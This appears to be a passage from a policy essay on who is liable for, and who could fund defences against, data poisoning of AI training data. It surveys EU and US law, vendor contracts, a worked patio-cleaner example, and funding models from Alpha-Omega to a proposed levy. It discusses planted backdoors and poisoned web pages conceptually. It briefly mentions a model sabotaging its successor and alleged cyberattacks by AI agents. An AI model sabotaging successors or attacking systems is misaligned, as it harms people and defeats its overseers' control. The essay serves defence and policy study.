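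Free models raise a similar difficulty. If a university that gives away a model is exempt, the garden-centre chain that builds a chatbot on it becomes the first commercial user, and the chain knows least about the data. It could protect itself by choosing a model whose developer promises to cover such losses. The carmaker BYD has made a similar promise, accepting financial liability for accidents while its cars drive themselves, according to a post published by ISACA, an association for technology auditors. But such a promise costs money, and customers who underestimate a risk tend not to pay for protection against it, so a chain that has never heard of data poisoning will probably take the free model.

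## Whom do laws and contracts hold responsible now?

BYD's promise to cover accidents is voluntary, and no leading AI developer appears to offer customers anything similar for poisoned data. As of December 2026, no EU or US law seems to make anyone responsible for keeping shared web data clean. Several EU laws come close, but they impose duties on companies that sell AI, not on the non-profits that collect the data.

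### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties fall on "providers", who develop an AI system or model and offer it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use a system in their work. It also covers importers, distributors and manufacturers that build AI into their products (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer in California that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris.

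The garden-centre chain is a deployer in the ordinary sense because it uses someone else's model. Legally, it is probably also a provider, because it used that model to build a chatbot and put its own name on the chatbot.

Publishing data doesn't make anyone a provider or a deployer under the Act, so the gardener, Common Crawl and the makers of FineWeb have no direct duties for the pages they publish or copy. A dataset maintainer that also releases a model would have duties for the model. Any pressure to clean the data has to come from the companies that use it.

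### High-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a product. A chatbot that gives pruning advice isn't high-risk. But if the chain adapted it to rank job applicants, the chain would take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system.

The provider would then have to manage its training data, which includes keeping track of where the data came from and how people cleaned it, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but the Commission's *Article 15* does, and it requires providers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or a ready-made model used in training.

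Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest duty in EU law to resist data poisoning, and that duty falls on a company that may never have seen the data. The words "where appropriate" also leave it unclear how much checking is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the corresponding rule for the most advanced general-purpose models.

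The Act uses contracts to address the information problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The Commission's AI Office may publish free model terms for these agreements, and could use them to require suppliers to report poisoned data.

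Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement. Article 25 doesn't mention datasets, so it is unclear whether a dataset counts as a component. If it does, FineWeb would probably qualify for the exception because it has an open licence. Common Crawl's position is less certain because its own terms of use restrict some uses of its archive. Recital 89 encourages open-source suppliers to publish data sheets describing their work, but doesn't require them to.

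The exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, even free ones. A university that gives away such a model formally needs a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, though anyone can download the model without telling the university.

Article 25 also covers the company that first sold a complete AI system that someone else has made high-risk. That company must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not make its system high-risk, which could take just one sentence in its terms.

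### What the EU postponed

The duties in Articles 10, 15 and 25 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

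Older systems can stay exempt for much longer. If a company sells even one unit of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling that tool afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

The same regulation made enforcement a little tougher by adding fines for failing to cooperate or to sign supplier agreements. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a provider that neglected its training data would face the same maximum. The Act's highest fines, which Penningtons gives as €35 million or 7%, are for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

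### General-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give the documentation to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers with models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

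The technical file has to cover where the data came from, how the developer filtered it and how the developer tried to detect unsuitable sources, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A regulator could therefore ask a developer what it does about poisoning. The developer has to describe its measures, but Article 53 sets no minimum standard for them.

The public sees only a summary of the training data. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers must list the websites that supplied the most data. The small gardening site would almost certainly be missing, even if it supplied the planted comment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to provide transparency and help people such as copyright holders use their rights, which may explain why it is of so little use for finding poison. The official template also asks developers to name the large public datasets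 they used, so a maintainer that discovered poison could still use the summaries to see which developers to warn.

Developers that publish a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical file or the information for companies building on the model, but they still have to publish the summary. This exemption doesn't apply to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

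artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the developers of these models extra duties to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention data poisoning. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption to critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Subtle bias in a model's answers towards one government or one brand of car would probably not qualify.

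The Act therefore mentions poisoning in its rule for the company that builds a hiring tool but not in its rule for the company that trained the underlying model, even though the second company has the data, staff and money to defend against it.

### One line in the code of practice

A voluntary code partly fills this gap. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the Act, and developers of the most advanced models can sign its safety and security chapter. An appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to "checking training data for indications of tampering".

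The code's check for tampering with training data is the closest leading developers have come to a direct promise to look for poisoned data, but it appears in a list of protections against insider threats, such as a dishonest employee or a model that sabotages its successor. A developer could argue that the check doesn't cover a comment planted on a public website, because the comment comes from outside and the crawler copies it accurately, so nobody has tampered with the developer's data. The better reading is that the check should look for both insider tampering and outside poisoning, because the stated aim is to reduce sabotage of training and a backdoor does the same damage whoever planted it. The code doesn't specify how thorough the check must be.

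The code may also let outsiders examine the data. Signatories generally have to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They must also give evaluators relevant training data where appropriate for the risk under study, so an evaluator investigating backdoors would have good reason to request it.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, although many companies build on their free models. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. But signing such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the July 2026 regulation.

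### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover a dataset?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security rules for products that contain software. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and must meet the remaining requirements from 11 December 2027. They must check that components from other suppliers, including free ones written by volunteers, don't make their product insecure. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell whoever maintains it.

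A rule like this would suit shared web data very well, because it requires the commercial user to do the checking and report the findings to the source. But the Act defines software as computer code and a component as software or hardware. A collection of web pages is neither, so the Act almost certainly doesn't cover datasets. It would cover an AI assistant installed on a customer's laptop as a product, but generally not a chatbot that runs only on a website.

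The Act's category of "open-source software steward" is also a useful model for dealing with non-profits. It covers organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators cannot fine it. LAION might qualify for its work on the img2dataset software, but not for its lists of images. If lawmakers extended the category to datasets, Common Crawl could be required to pass on warnings about poisoned pages without risking a fine that would close it.

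### Is a bad answer a defective product?

The laws described so far don't compensate anyone. Fines collected by the AI Office, for example, go into the EU's general budget. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Victims will have to rely mainly on the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and explicitly includes software, whether customers install it or use it online. Blycha and colleagues note that courts will take into account how people can reasonably be expected to use a product and its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. It also can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as a poisoner,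 contributed to the harm.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. Like the refund rule for American banks, these rules could encourage better record-keeping.

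But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data. It excludes property and data that the owner uses only for work. Someone who loses only money because of a slanted recommendation can't claim.

It is also uncertain whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective, and no court appears to have decided the question. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the older directive that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper column didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. A developer would argue that a chatbot's answer is like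 the column's advice. The victim could reply that the defect is in the software, which produces dangerous answers because someone corrupted its training. That reply seems stronger when there is a backdoor, since a newspaper has no hidden mechanism that changes its contents for particular readers.

The same distinction affects dataset maintainers. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. Training data is intangible and shapes the model, but the finished model contains numbers adjusted to fit the data, not the pages it came from. A court could reasonably treat the data as information rather than a component.

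A non-profit that gives its data away should be safe from liability in either case. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A dataset isn't software, but companies can also defend themselves by showing that they never put an item on the market commercially. If a manufacturer builds free software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects. The same rule for data would protect Common Crawl and leave the developer that used its data liable. A company that sells datasets has much less protection.

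Developers have one more defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. They would use it for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Victims could answer that researchers have published warnings about poisoned web data since at least 2023, but knowing that poisoning is a danger doesn't make a particular backdoor discoverable, and current filters miss a lot of poisoned data.

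The table shows how the EU's rules apply to each party.

| Party | Main duty relevant to poisoning | Who is exempt | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner, crawl provider, dataset maintainer | None specifically for the data they publish | | |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage data, take measures against poisoning | Existing systems with no significant design change | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
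| Supplier to that provider | Agree in writing to supply information and help | Free and open-source components, except general-purpose models | The same dates |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document data sources and publish a summary | Free and open models, from the documentation only | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a most advanced model | Reduce systemic risks, provide cybersecurity | No exemption for open models | 2 August 2025 |
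| Manufacturer of a product with software | Check software and hardware components | Non-commercial open-source developers | 11 December 2027 |
| Manufacturer of a defective product | Compensate injured individuals | Non-commercial open-source developers | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### Britain and the United States rely mostly on advice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Developers who train on public data will probably discover poison only after training, if at all, so the code instructs them to record the address of each page and the date they collected it. They can then check a reported attack against these records. Common Crawl's files already contain both details, so developers who use them would mainly need to keep that information. The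 European standards body ETSI has since published a standard based on the code, and buyers can write that standard into contracts.

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and other American and allied cybersecurity agencies is also advice, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. It recommends that dataset maintainers attach hashes to linked content and that users discard files that don't match. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless could still use the guidance as evidence of good practice, even though discarding mismatched files means losing some images.

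Under a White House accord from September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until the standards appear, it is unclear whether auditors will have to examine training data. The six companies do not include Common Crawl or any other non-profit supplier of web data.

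California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, goes further on disclosure. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including who supplied or owns them and whether the developer cleaned them, but it does not require developers to check the data for poisoning.

American courts have not yet ruled on harm from poisoned web data, but related cases show which arguments a victim might use. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether safeguards are adequate. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, so a ruling may have little bearing on data. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling software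 to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. That decision could help someone sue a supplier as well as the company that used its product.

The closest precedent for a wrong answer may be a 1991 federal appeals case. Two people relied on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. American law therefore draws much the same uncertain line as European law, but without the EU's new rules on proof.

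### What the contracts promise

Where the law does not assign this cost, the parties could allocate it by contract, but most standard terms pass the risk to the next user.

Common Crawl offers its archive "as is", with no promise that the contents are accurate or safe. Under its terms, users also agree to cover claims against Common Crawl that arise from their use of the archive. FineWeb has an open data licence with a similar disclaimer, and its users must also follow Common Crawl's terms. These terms are reasonable for organisations that charge nothing.

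Developers sell their models on terms that aren't much more generous. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms capped their liability, in most cases, at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend customers against claims that the service or its training data infringed intellectual property, but neither made a comparable promise about poisoned data.

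Developers made the copyright promise even though they can't be certain that billions of pages are free of copyright problems, just as they can't be certain that the pages are free of poison. They probably accepted the copyright risk because large customers were worried about lawsuits and would have bought elsewhere. Customers could win similar cover for poisoning if enough of them asked, but so far they have seen copyright lawsuits and no confirmed backdoor from web data.

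Deployers get even less protection with free models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 provides the model without a warranty and requires users to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from their use of it. If the garden chain builds on Llama and a customer sues Meta over the chain's use of the model, the chain may have to pay Meta's costs.

Penningtons advises buyers to negotiate additional terms, including guarantees of data integrity, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear division of liability. A bank could probably get some of these terms, but a chain of garden centres would usually have to accept the standard contract or find another supplier.

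Even a good contract can't make a supplier disclose a risk that nobody knows about. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using AI may not know about a risk created earlier in the chain. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know about it, or may have supplied something that is dangerous only when combined with another company's technology. A disclosure clause can help with the first problem. For the other two, the buyer needs the supplier to promise to cover the loss, which a supplier can do even if it can't foresee the loss.

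### One poisoned comment, from the website to the bill

Suppose someone posts comments on hundreds of websites claiming that undiluted patio cleaner cures a common tree disease. One of these is the comment under the apple-tree article. Common Crawl copies the pages, a maintainer's filters keep them, and a developer trains a model on the resulting dataset. In February 2027 the garden chain launches a chatbot built on that model, and the chatbot repeats the advice.

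A customer burns her hands and loses 6,000 (euros or dollars) in medical bills and wages. The cleaner also kills trees worth 4,000 in her garden. A commercial fruit grower follows the same advice and loses trees worth 50,000. The chain spends 100,000 to withdraw and replace the chatbot, so the total loss is 160,000. The chain had paid the developer 30,000 over the past year. In this example, investigators can prove that the comments caused the bad advice, though in practice they might not be able to.

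The poisoner ought to pay for everything, but nobody can find them. In the United States, section 230 protects the gardener from liability for other people's posts. A similar EU rule does so at least until the gardener learns that a post is illegal. Common Crawl and the dataset maintainer gave their data away without any guarantee. The remaining parties who could bear the cost are the developer, the chain and the victims.

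| Loss | Amount | Who probably bears it in the EU | Who probably bears it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's injury | 6,000 | The chain or the developer, if the court finds a defect | The customer, unless she can prove negligence or a defect |
| Customer's trees | 4,000 | The chain or the developer, on the same condition | The customer, on the same condition |
| Commercial grower's trees | 50,000 | The grower, unless it can prove negligence | The grower, unless it can prove negligence or a defect |
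| Replacing the chatbot | 100,000 | The chain, apart from up to 30,000 under its contract | The chain, apart from up to 30,000 under its contract |

In the EU, the customer has a reasonable chance of recovering her 10,000 without proving that anyone was careless. She could sue the chain, which put its name on the chatbot, or the developer, whose model was a component of it. She would probably choose the chain, because she knows who it is. The chain could then try to recover the money from the developer, but their contract might limit the amount.

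The commercial grower can't claim under the directive, because it is a business and kept the trees for commercial use. It would have to prove negligence under national law, and might struggle to show what a careful developer or retailer should have done.

In the United States, the customer would have to persuade a state court that the chatbot was a defective product or that someone had been careless. She might have a better chance suing the chain than the developer. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. American courts don't have to follow that decision, but a retailer that gives customers dangerous advice under its own name would find it hard to blame the software. The chain's loss of 100,000 is purely financial, and American product liability law generally leaves such losses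 to contracts.

Without negligence claims, the developer could pay at most a quarter of the total in the EU, made up of the customer's 10,000 and the chain's 30,000. It would pay the 30,000 only if the chain could show a breach of their contract, which is difficult when the developer promised so little about the data. If the customer sued only the chain and the chain recovered nothing from the developer, the developer would pay nothing.

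## Can the companies that use the data pay for its defence together?

Technology companies already pool money to protect free software they all use. They began to do this on a large scale in 2014, after researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL that let strangers read passwords and keys from a web server's memory. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, yet its foundation received only about $2,000 a year in donations, as Krawczyk reported for Digital Trends. The foundation earned the rest of its income from support contracts, never took in more than $1 million in a year, and had one full-time employee.

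Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars into joint funds for software security, mostly after a crisis. Nobody appears to have set up an equivalent for web data.

### From Heartbleed to xz

Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, announced a joint fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The organisers promised to review the needs of the most important projects in advance instead of relying on appeals after a crisis (Linux Foundation, *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*). They asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years, according to eWeek. By the end of May the fund had reached $5.4 million, the equivalent of eighteen companies paying for the full three years (Internet News, *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*, 2014).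 The first grants went to OpenSSL and two other widely used projects, and the Linux Foundation (2014) announced a security audit of OpenSSL.

In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one specially written line of text. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained Log4j. The 2014 fund had concentrated on a few well-known projects, so it offered little protection against flaws in the thousands of others.

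The xz incident is a closer parallel to data poisoning because someone added the flaw on purpose. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the overworked volunteer who maintained xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and then added a backdoor. In March 2024, before most users had installed the affected version, a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and discovered the backdoor. Extra money for audits might not have stopped Jia Tan, but a second, paid maintainer would have made it harder for a stranger to win control by offering free help.

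### What Alpha-Omega's grants have paid for

The main joint fund today is Alpha-Omega, which started in February 2022, two months after the Log4j disclosure, with money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports nearly $4.5 million in grants that year.

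| Recipient | What the grant paid for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, an operating system | $137,500 for two audits | Found critical flaws that could let an attacker escape from a virtual machine |
| Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers | A full-time security engineer | Faster responses and more frequent security updates |
| Eclipse Foundation | A security team for over 400 projects | A second proof of identity at login for all its code repositories |
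| OpenRefactory | Analysis of over 9,000 software packages | 75 bugs reported, 30 of them serious |

Alpha-Omega invested another $5.8 million in 14 projects in 2025, according to OpenSSF (2026). OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 60 audits and similar engagements that year, and 52 vulnerabilities that developers fixed.

These results are useful, but they don't show how many attacks the money prevented. In 2025 attackers still took over maintainers' accounts and added malicious code to packages with billions of weekly downloads. There might have been more such attacks without the grants, but nobody has published a comparison that could show this. A fund for web data would face the same difficulty, since a lack of known backdoors could mean either that the defence works or that nobody has found the backdoors that exist.

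In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is 25 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together gave Common Crawl in 2024. The companies had an urgent reason to contribute because AI models had become good at finding software flaws. AWS cites an Anthropic model that found more than 500 serious ones. The funders run much of this software in their own products, so an attacker who finds a flaw first can hurt them immediately. Poisoned web data has not yet caused a comparable public crisis.

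Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that "grant funding alone" would not help security teams cope with the flood of AI-generated reports. Someone has to read each report and decide whether the flaw it describes is real. Reports of poisoned pages would need the same work. If an organisation received money for a detector but not for people to check its results, it could make a maintainer's job harder.

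### Anthropic's gift to Apache

On 7 April 2026 the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which looks after Log4j and hundreds of other projects, announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic for its "infrastructure, security, and community". The gift was six times Anthropic's recorded yearly donation to Common Crawl.

The next day Apache launched a Responsible AI Initiative, initially funded by Anthropic's donation and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega. According to FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026), Apache hopes to raise $10 million for the programme, which will last at least three years. It will give Apache's projects access to AI models, support software that AI developers use, and pay for events. Some of this should improve security, including in programs that process training data, but a secure program working as intended can still process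 a poisoned page.

Anthropic has offered much more in kind than in cash. For Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its models to find software flaws, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits usually cost the donor less than their face value, and the recipient can't use them to pay salaries.

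Credits could still help a dataset maintainer who wants to screen text with a model. The main doubt is whether the screening would work, since the six models tested on Poison Fountain's documents often disagreed with human reviewers. A donor could test this by paying to screen a small part of a crawl before funding the rest.

### Let's Encrypt and its sponsors

Membership gives a shared service steadier income than one-off gifts. The most successful example in web security is probably Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives away certificates. A certificate is a small file that lets a browser confirm which website it has reached and encrypt the connection. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) found in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for one in 2015. Browsers loaded 39% of pages over encrypted connections that year. The figure is now above 95% in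 many parts of the world, although Let's Encrypt doesn't claim all the credit for the increase.

*Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) gives the service's budget and reach at three points in time. The last row divides the budget by the number of domains.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | 8–9 | 12 |
| Yearly budget | $1 million | $2.6 million | $4.5 million |
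| Domains served | 300,000 | 63 million | 500 million |
| Cost per domain | $3.33 | 4.1 cents | 0.9 cents |

By the end of 2025 Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites. Its costs grew slowly because software does almost all the work. To check that someone controls a website, the software gives them a random code to place at a particular address on the site and then looks for it there, so no employee has to make a judgement. Staff were the largest expense in the 2017 budget, at $2.06 million out of $2.91 million (Let's Encrypt, 2016), but each engineer could serve millions of sites.

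Publishing hashes could become cheaper per user in much the same way. Screening text for poison probably would not, because people have to read the doubtful pages and attackers keep changing what they write.

Sponsors of Let's Encrypt had good reasons to want the service. In 2016 a top-level sponsorship cost $350,000 a year, or $300,000 with a three-year commitment, according to eWeek's *Let's Encrypt Internet Security Initiative Exits Beta*. At the 2015 average price, a hosting company would have paid slightly more than $350,000 for certificates for 2,000 customers. Mozilla makes a browser, and Cisco and Akamai sell network services, so these three early sponsors gained from a safer web.

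This doesn't fully explain why they kept paying, because they could have used the certificates for free. Sponsors also get public recognition, and some have employees on the board of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. A large hosting company may fear that the service would shrink or close without its money. The sums are small enough to be worth paying to avoid this risk, even if competitors benefit too.

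Companies have a weaker reason to join a service that screens web data. A website owner could see the $178 saving at once, but a developer that uses a list of poisoned pages may never know whether the list prevented a backdoor. Recognition might matter more, because membership could help developers win customers if deployers began asking who supported the service, though it wouldn't prove that a developer's model was free of backdoors.

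Let's Encrypt has also reduced its dependence on sponsors. Aas and colleagues report that sponsors provided 83% of ISRG's funding in 2018, but ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts their share at 40% for the first ten months of 2025. Grants, including public money, and individual gifts supplied much of the rest. ISRG's income still varies a lot. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*, which cover all of ISRG's projects, show revenue of $8.1 million in 2022, $5.2 million in 2023 and $9.6 million in 2024. In 2023 ISRG spent $2.7 million more than it received, and its reserves fell to $3.4 million. A screening service with income this uneven would also need reserves, so that attackers couldn't take advantage of a bad year.

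### Wikimedia's paying customers

Organisations can also charge for access to data and spend some of the money on protecting it. Wikimedia does this through Wikimedia Enterprise, which gives companies fast access to large amounts of its content in a convenient format. In January 2026 the service named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, alongside Google and several smaller companies (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026).

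Wikimedia Enterprise took in $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, up from $3.4 million the year before, according to the technology site article *Wikipedia Strikes Historic AI Revenue Deals with Tech Giants on 25th Anniversary*. That was about 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue, but nearly three times what the foundation spent on internet hosting in 2023–24. The service has since reported that it makes a profit.

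There is no public sign that any of these contracts requires Wikimedia to check for poisoning or sets money aside for moderators. The closest feature is the credibility signals that customers receive, including an estimate of how likely volunteers are to undo an edit. Developers could use this estimate to leave out edits that look like vandalism before training, but nothing obliges them to do so.

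Wikimedia's customers could pay for a specific improvement, such as delaying the release of each monthly copy by a day while moderators correct it. The delay would also protect people who use the data for free, and it would cost little compared with $8.3 million a year, but the companies would probably have to ask for it.

*Mining the commons*, an article on the politics of these deals, argues that they come "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process in which landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared. The comparison is too strong as long as anyone can download Wikipedia for free, but the free service can still get worse. Wikimedia now releases free copies once a month instead of twice. Nothing suggests that the paid service caused this change, but if the free service fell far enough behind the paid one, researchers would have older data than companies.

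### Fees for crawling

Website owners could charge crawlers directly. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly 20% of the web according to Digiday, lets them set a price for each page. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, told Digiday that Cloudflare's default settings may matter more than the options it offers, because many owners will never change the defaults.

Most owners would earn very little. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* says that even the site's own archive of more than 80,000 articles is probably worth "not very much" to an AI company that trains on billions of pages. If every site charged a tenth of a cent per page, the gardener with 50 pages would earn five cents each time a crawler copied the whole site, which wouldn't pay for a minute of comment moderation.

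At the same price, Common Crawl would have owed $2.2 million for its November 2026 release alone, more than it spent in all of 2024. A large developer could easily pay that, but Common Crawl would have to leave out the sites that charged, and everyone who relies on its archive would lose those pages.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) warns about technical standards that would let websites identify each crawler reliably and admit only those on an approved list. Sites could use the standards to block crawlers that overload them, but also to demand payment, which EFF says would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups. Common Crawl takes part in discussions of these standards and expects them to determine how websites treat crawlers like its own (*Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna*, 2026).

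Crawling fees could make poisoning worse, because an attacker will let crawlers in for free while an honest publisher may charge. Suppose a crawl contains a million honest pages and 100 poisoned ones. If fees lead the crawler to skip half of the honest pages, the poisoned share doubles from about 0.01% to 0.02%. This would matter most for attacks meant to slant a model's answers or damage it generally, and much less for simple backdoors.

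A company that pays a crawling fee gets access to a page but no promise about its contents. Website owners could charge more in return for a promise, for example, to moderate comments. A large news publisher might agree, because it already employs moderators. For millions of small sites, the cost of negotiating and checking the promise would exceed the fee.

Exempting non-profit crawlers from fees would keep Common Crawl open to researchers, but commercial developers could then avoid paying by downloading its archive. Common Crawl could ask large commercial users to pay instead, though it would have to change its terms and find a way to identify them.

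### Paying people who choose to contribute

Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, collects data from people who agree to supply it. Contributors can share their data openly, limit it to research or education, restrict where people may use it, or ask for payment (Gillin, 2026, *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*). The project grew out of Common Voice, to which more than half a million people have contributed speech in hundreds of languages.

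Under this arrangement, companies pay, but researchers keep free access if contributors want to give it. It may also reduce poisoning. Unlike an anonymous commenter on a web article, a community that supplies recordings in its own language has a reputation to protect and is known to the buyer, who can ask it about any problems.

Payment also creates a new reason to cheat, because people could earn more by submitting machine-made or copied material. The founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, says AI needs "clean" datasets, but the collective does not appear to have published a test for deliberate poisoning. The collective also cannot replace a crawl of billions of pages. It could do the most good for languages with little text online and few Wikipedia moderators, where a modest amount of well-documented data would make a large difference.

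### Pledges that depend on each other

A company may refuse to pay for a shared defence because it expects others to pay, or because it fears that nobody else will. A conditional pledge addresses the second reason, because each company promises to contribute only if enough others sign.

The screening service described earlier costs $6 million a year and saves each of ten developers $1 million. Suppose each developer is asked to pledge $600,000 on condition that all ten sign. If the others really would cancel, a developer that refuses ends the service and loses its own $400,000 gain, so no developer gains by refusing.

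If nine companies sign and one refuses, the nine might go ahead anyway, since each would pay about $667,000 and still gain $333,000. Each developer knows this and may try to be the one that refuses. The pledge works best when the service can't run without everyone, or when the companies expect to renew the pledge each year and want to be known for keeping their word.

A pledge is easier to arrange than a law and could start within months. It would suit a small group of large developers, several of which already contribute together to Alpha-Omega. But it cannot compel a company that refuses to pay.

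### A $10 million levy

A compulsory levy would close that gap. Only a government could impose one on every developer that sells in its market, but the developers themselves would provide the money. The example below assumes a service that costs $10 million a year and does three jobs:

- When a maintainer releases a list of links, the service downloads each file immediately and publishes its hash, so attackers have little time to replace anything first. This takes $1 million.
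- It keeps a register of known poisoned pages and websites, with the date of each discovery and the crawls that contain them. This takes $2 million, including appeals from owners who think the register is wrong.
- It screens each new crawl and attaches warnings to suspicious pages, at a cost of $6 million.

The last $1 million pays for outsiders to hide harmless test pages in a private copy of a crawl and measure how many the service misses. Without such tests, nobody could tell whether the screening was worth its cost.

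The whole budget is about twice that of Let's Encrypt, which seems reasonable for work that needs more human judgement. Let's Encrypt's engineers keep costs down by sparing browsers from having to contact its servers for every connection. A screening service should likewise publish one file of warnings for each crawl, which users can download and apply themselves, instead of answering a query about every page.

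Suppose five developers must share the cost. The figures are invented, and "compute" means the amount of calculation each developer uses to train its models.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of compute | Equal shares | By revenue | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $12 billion | 40% | $2 million | $6 million | $4 million |
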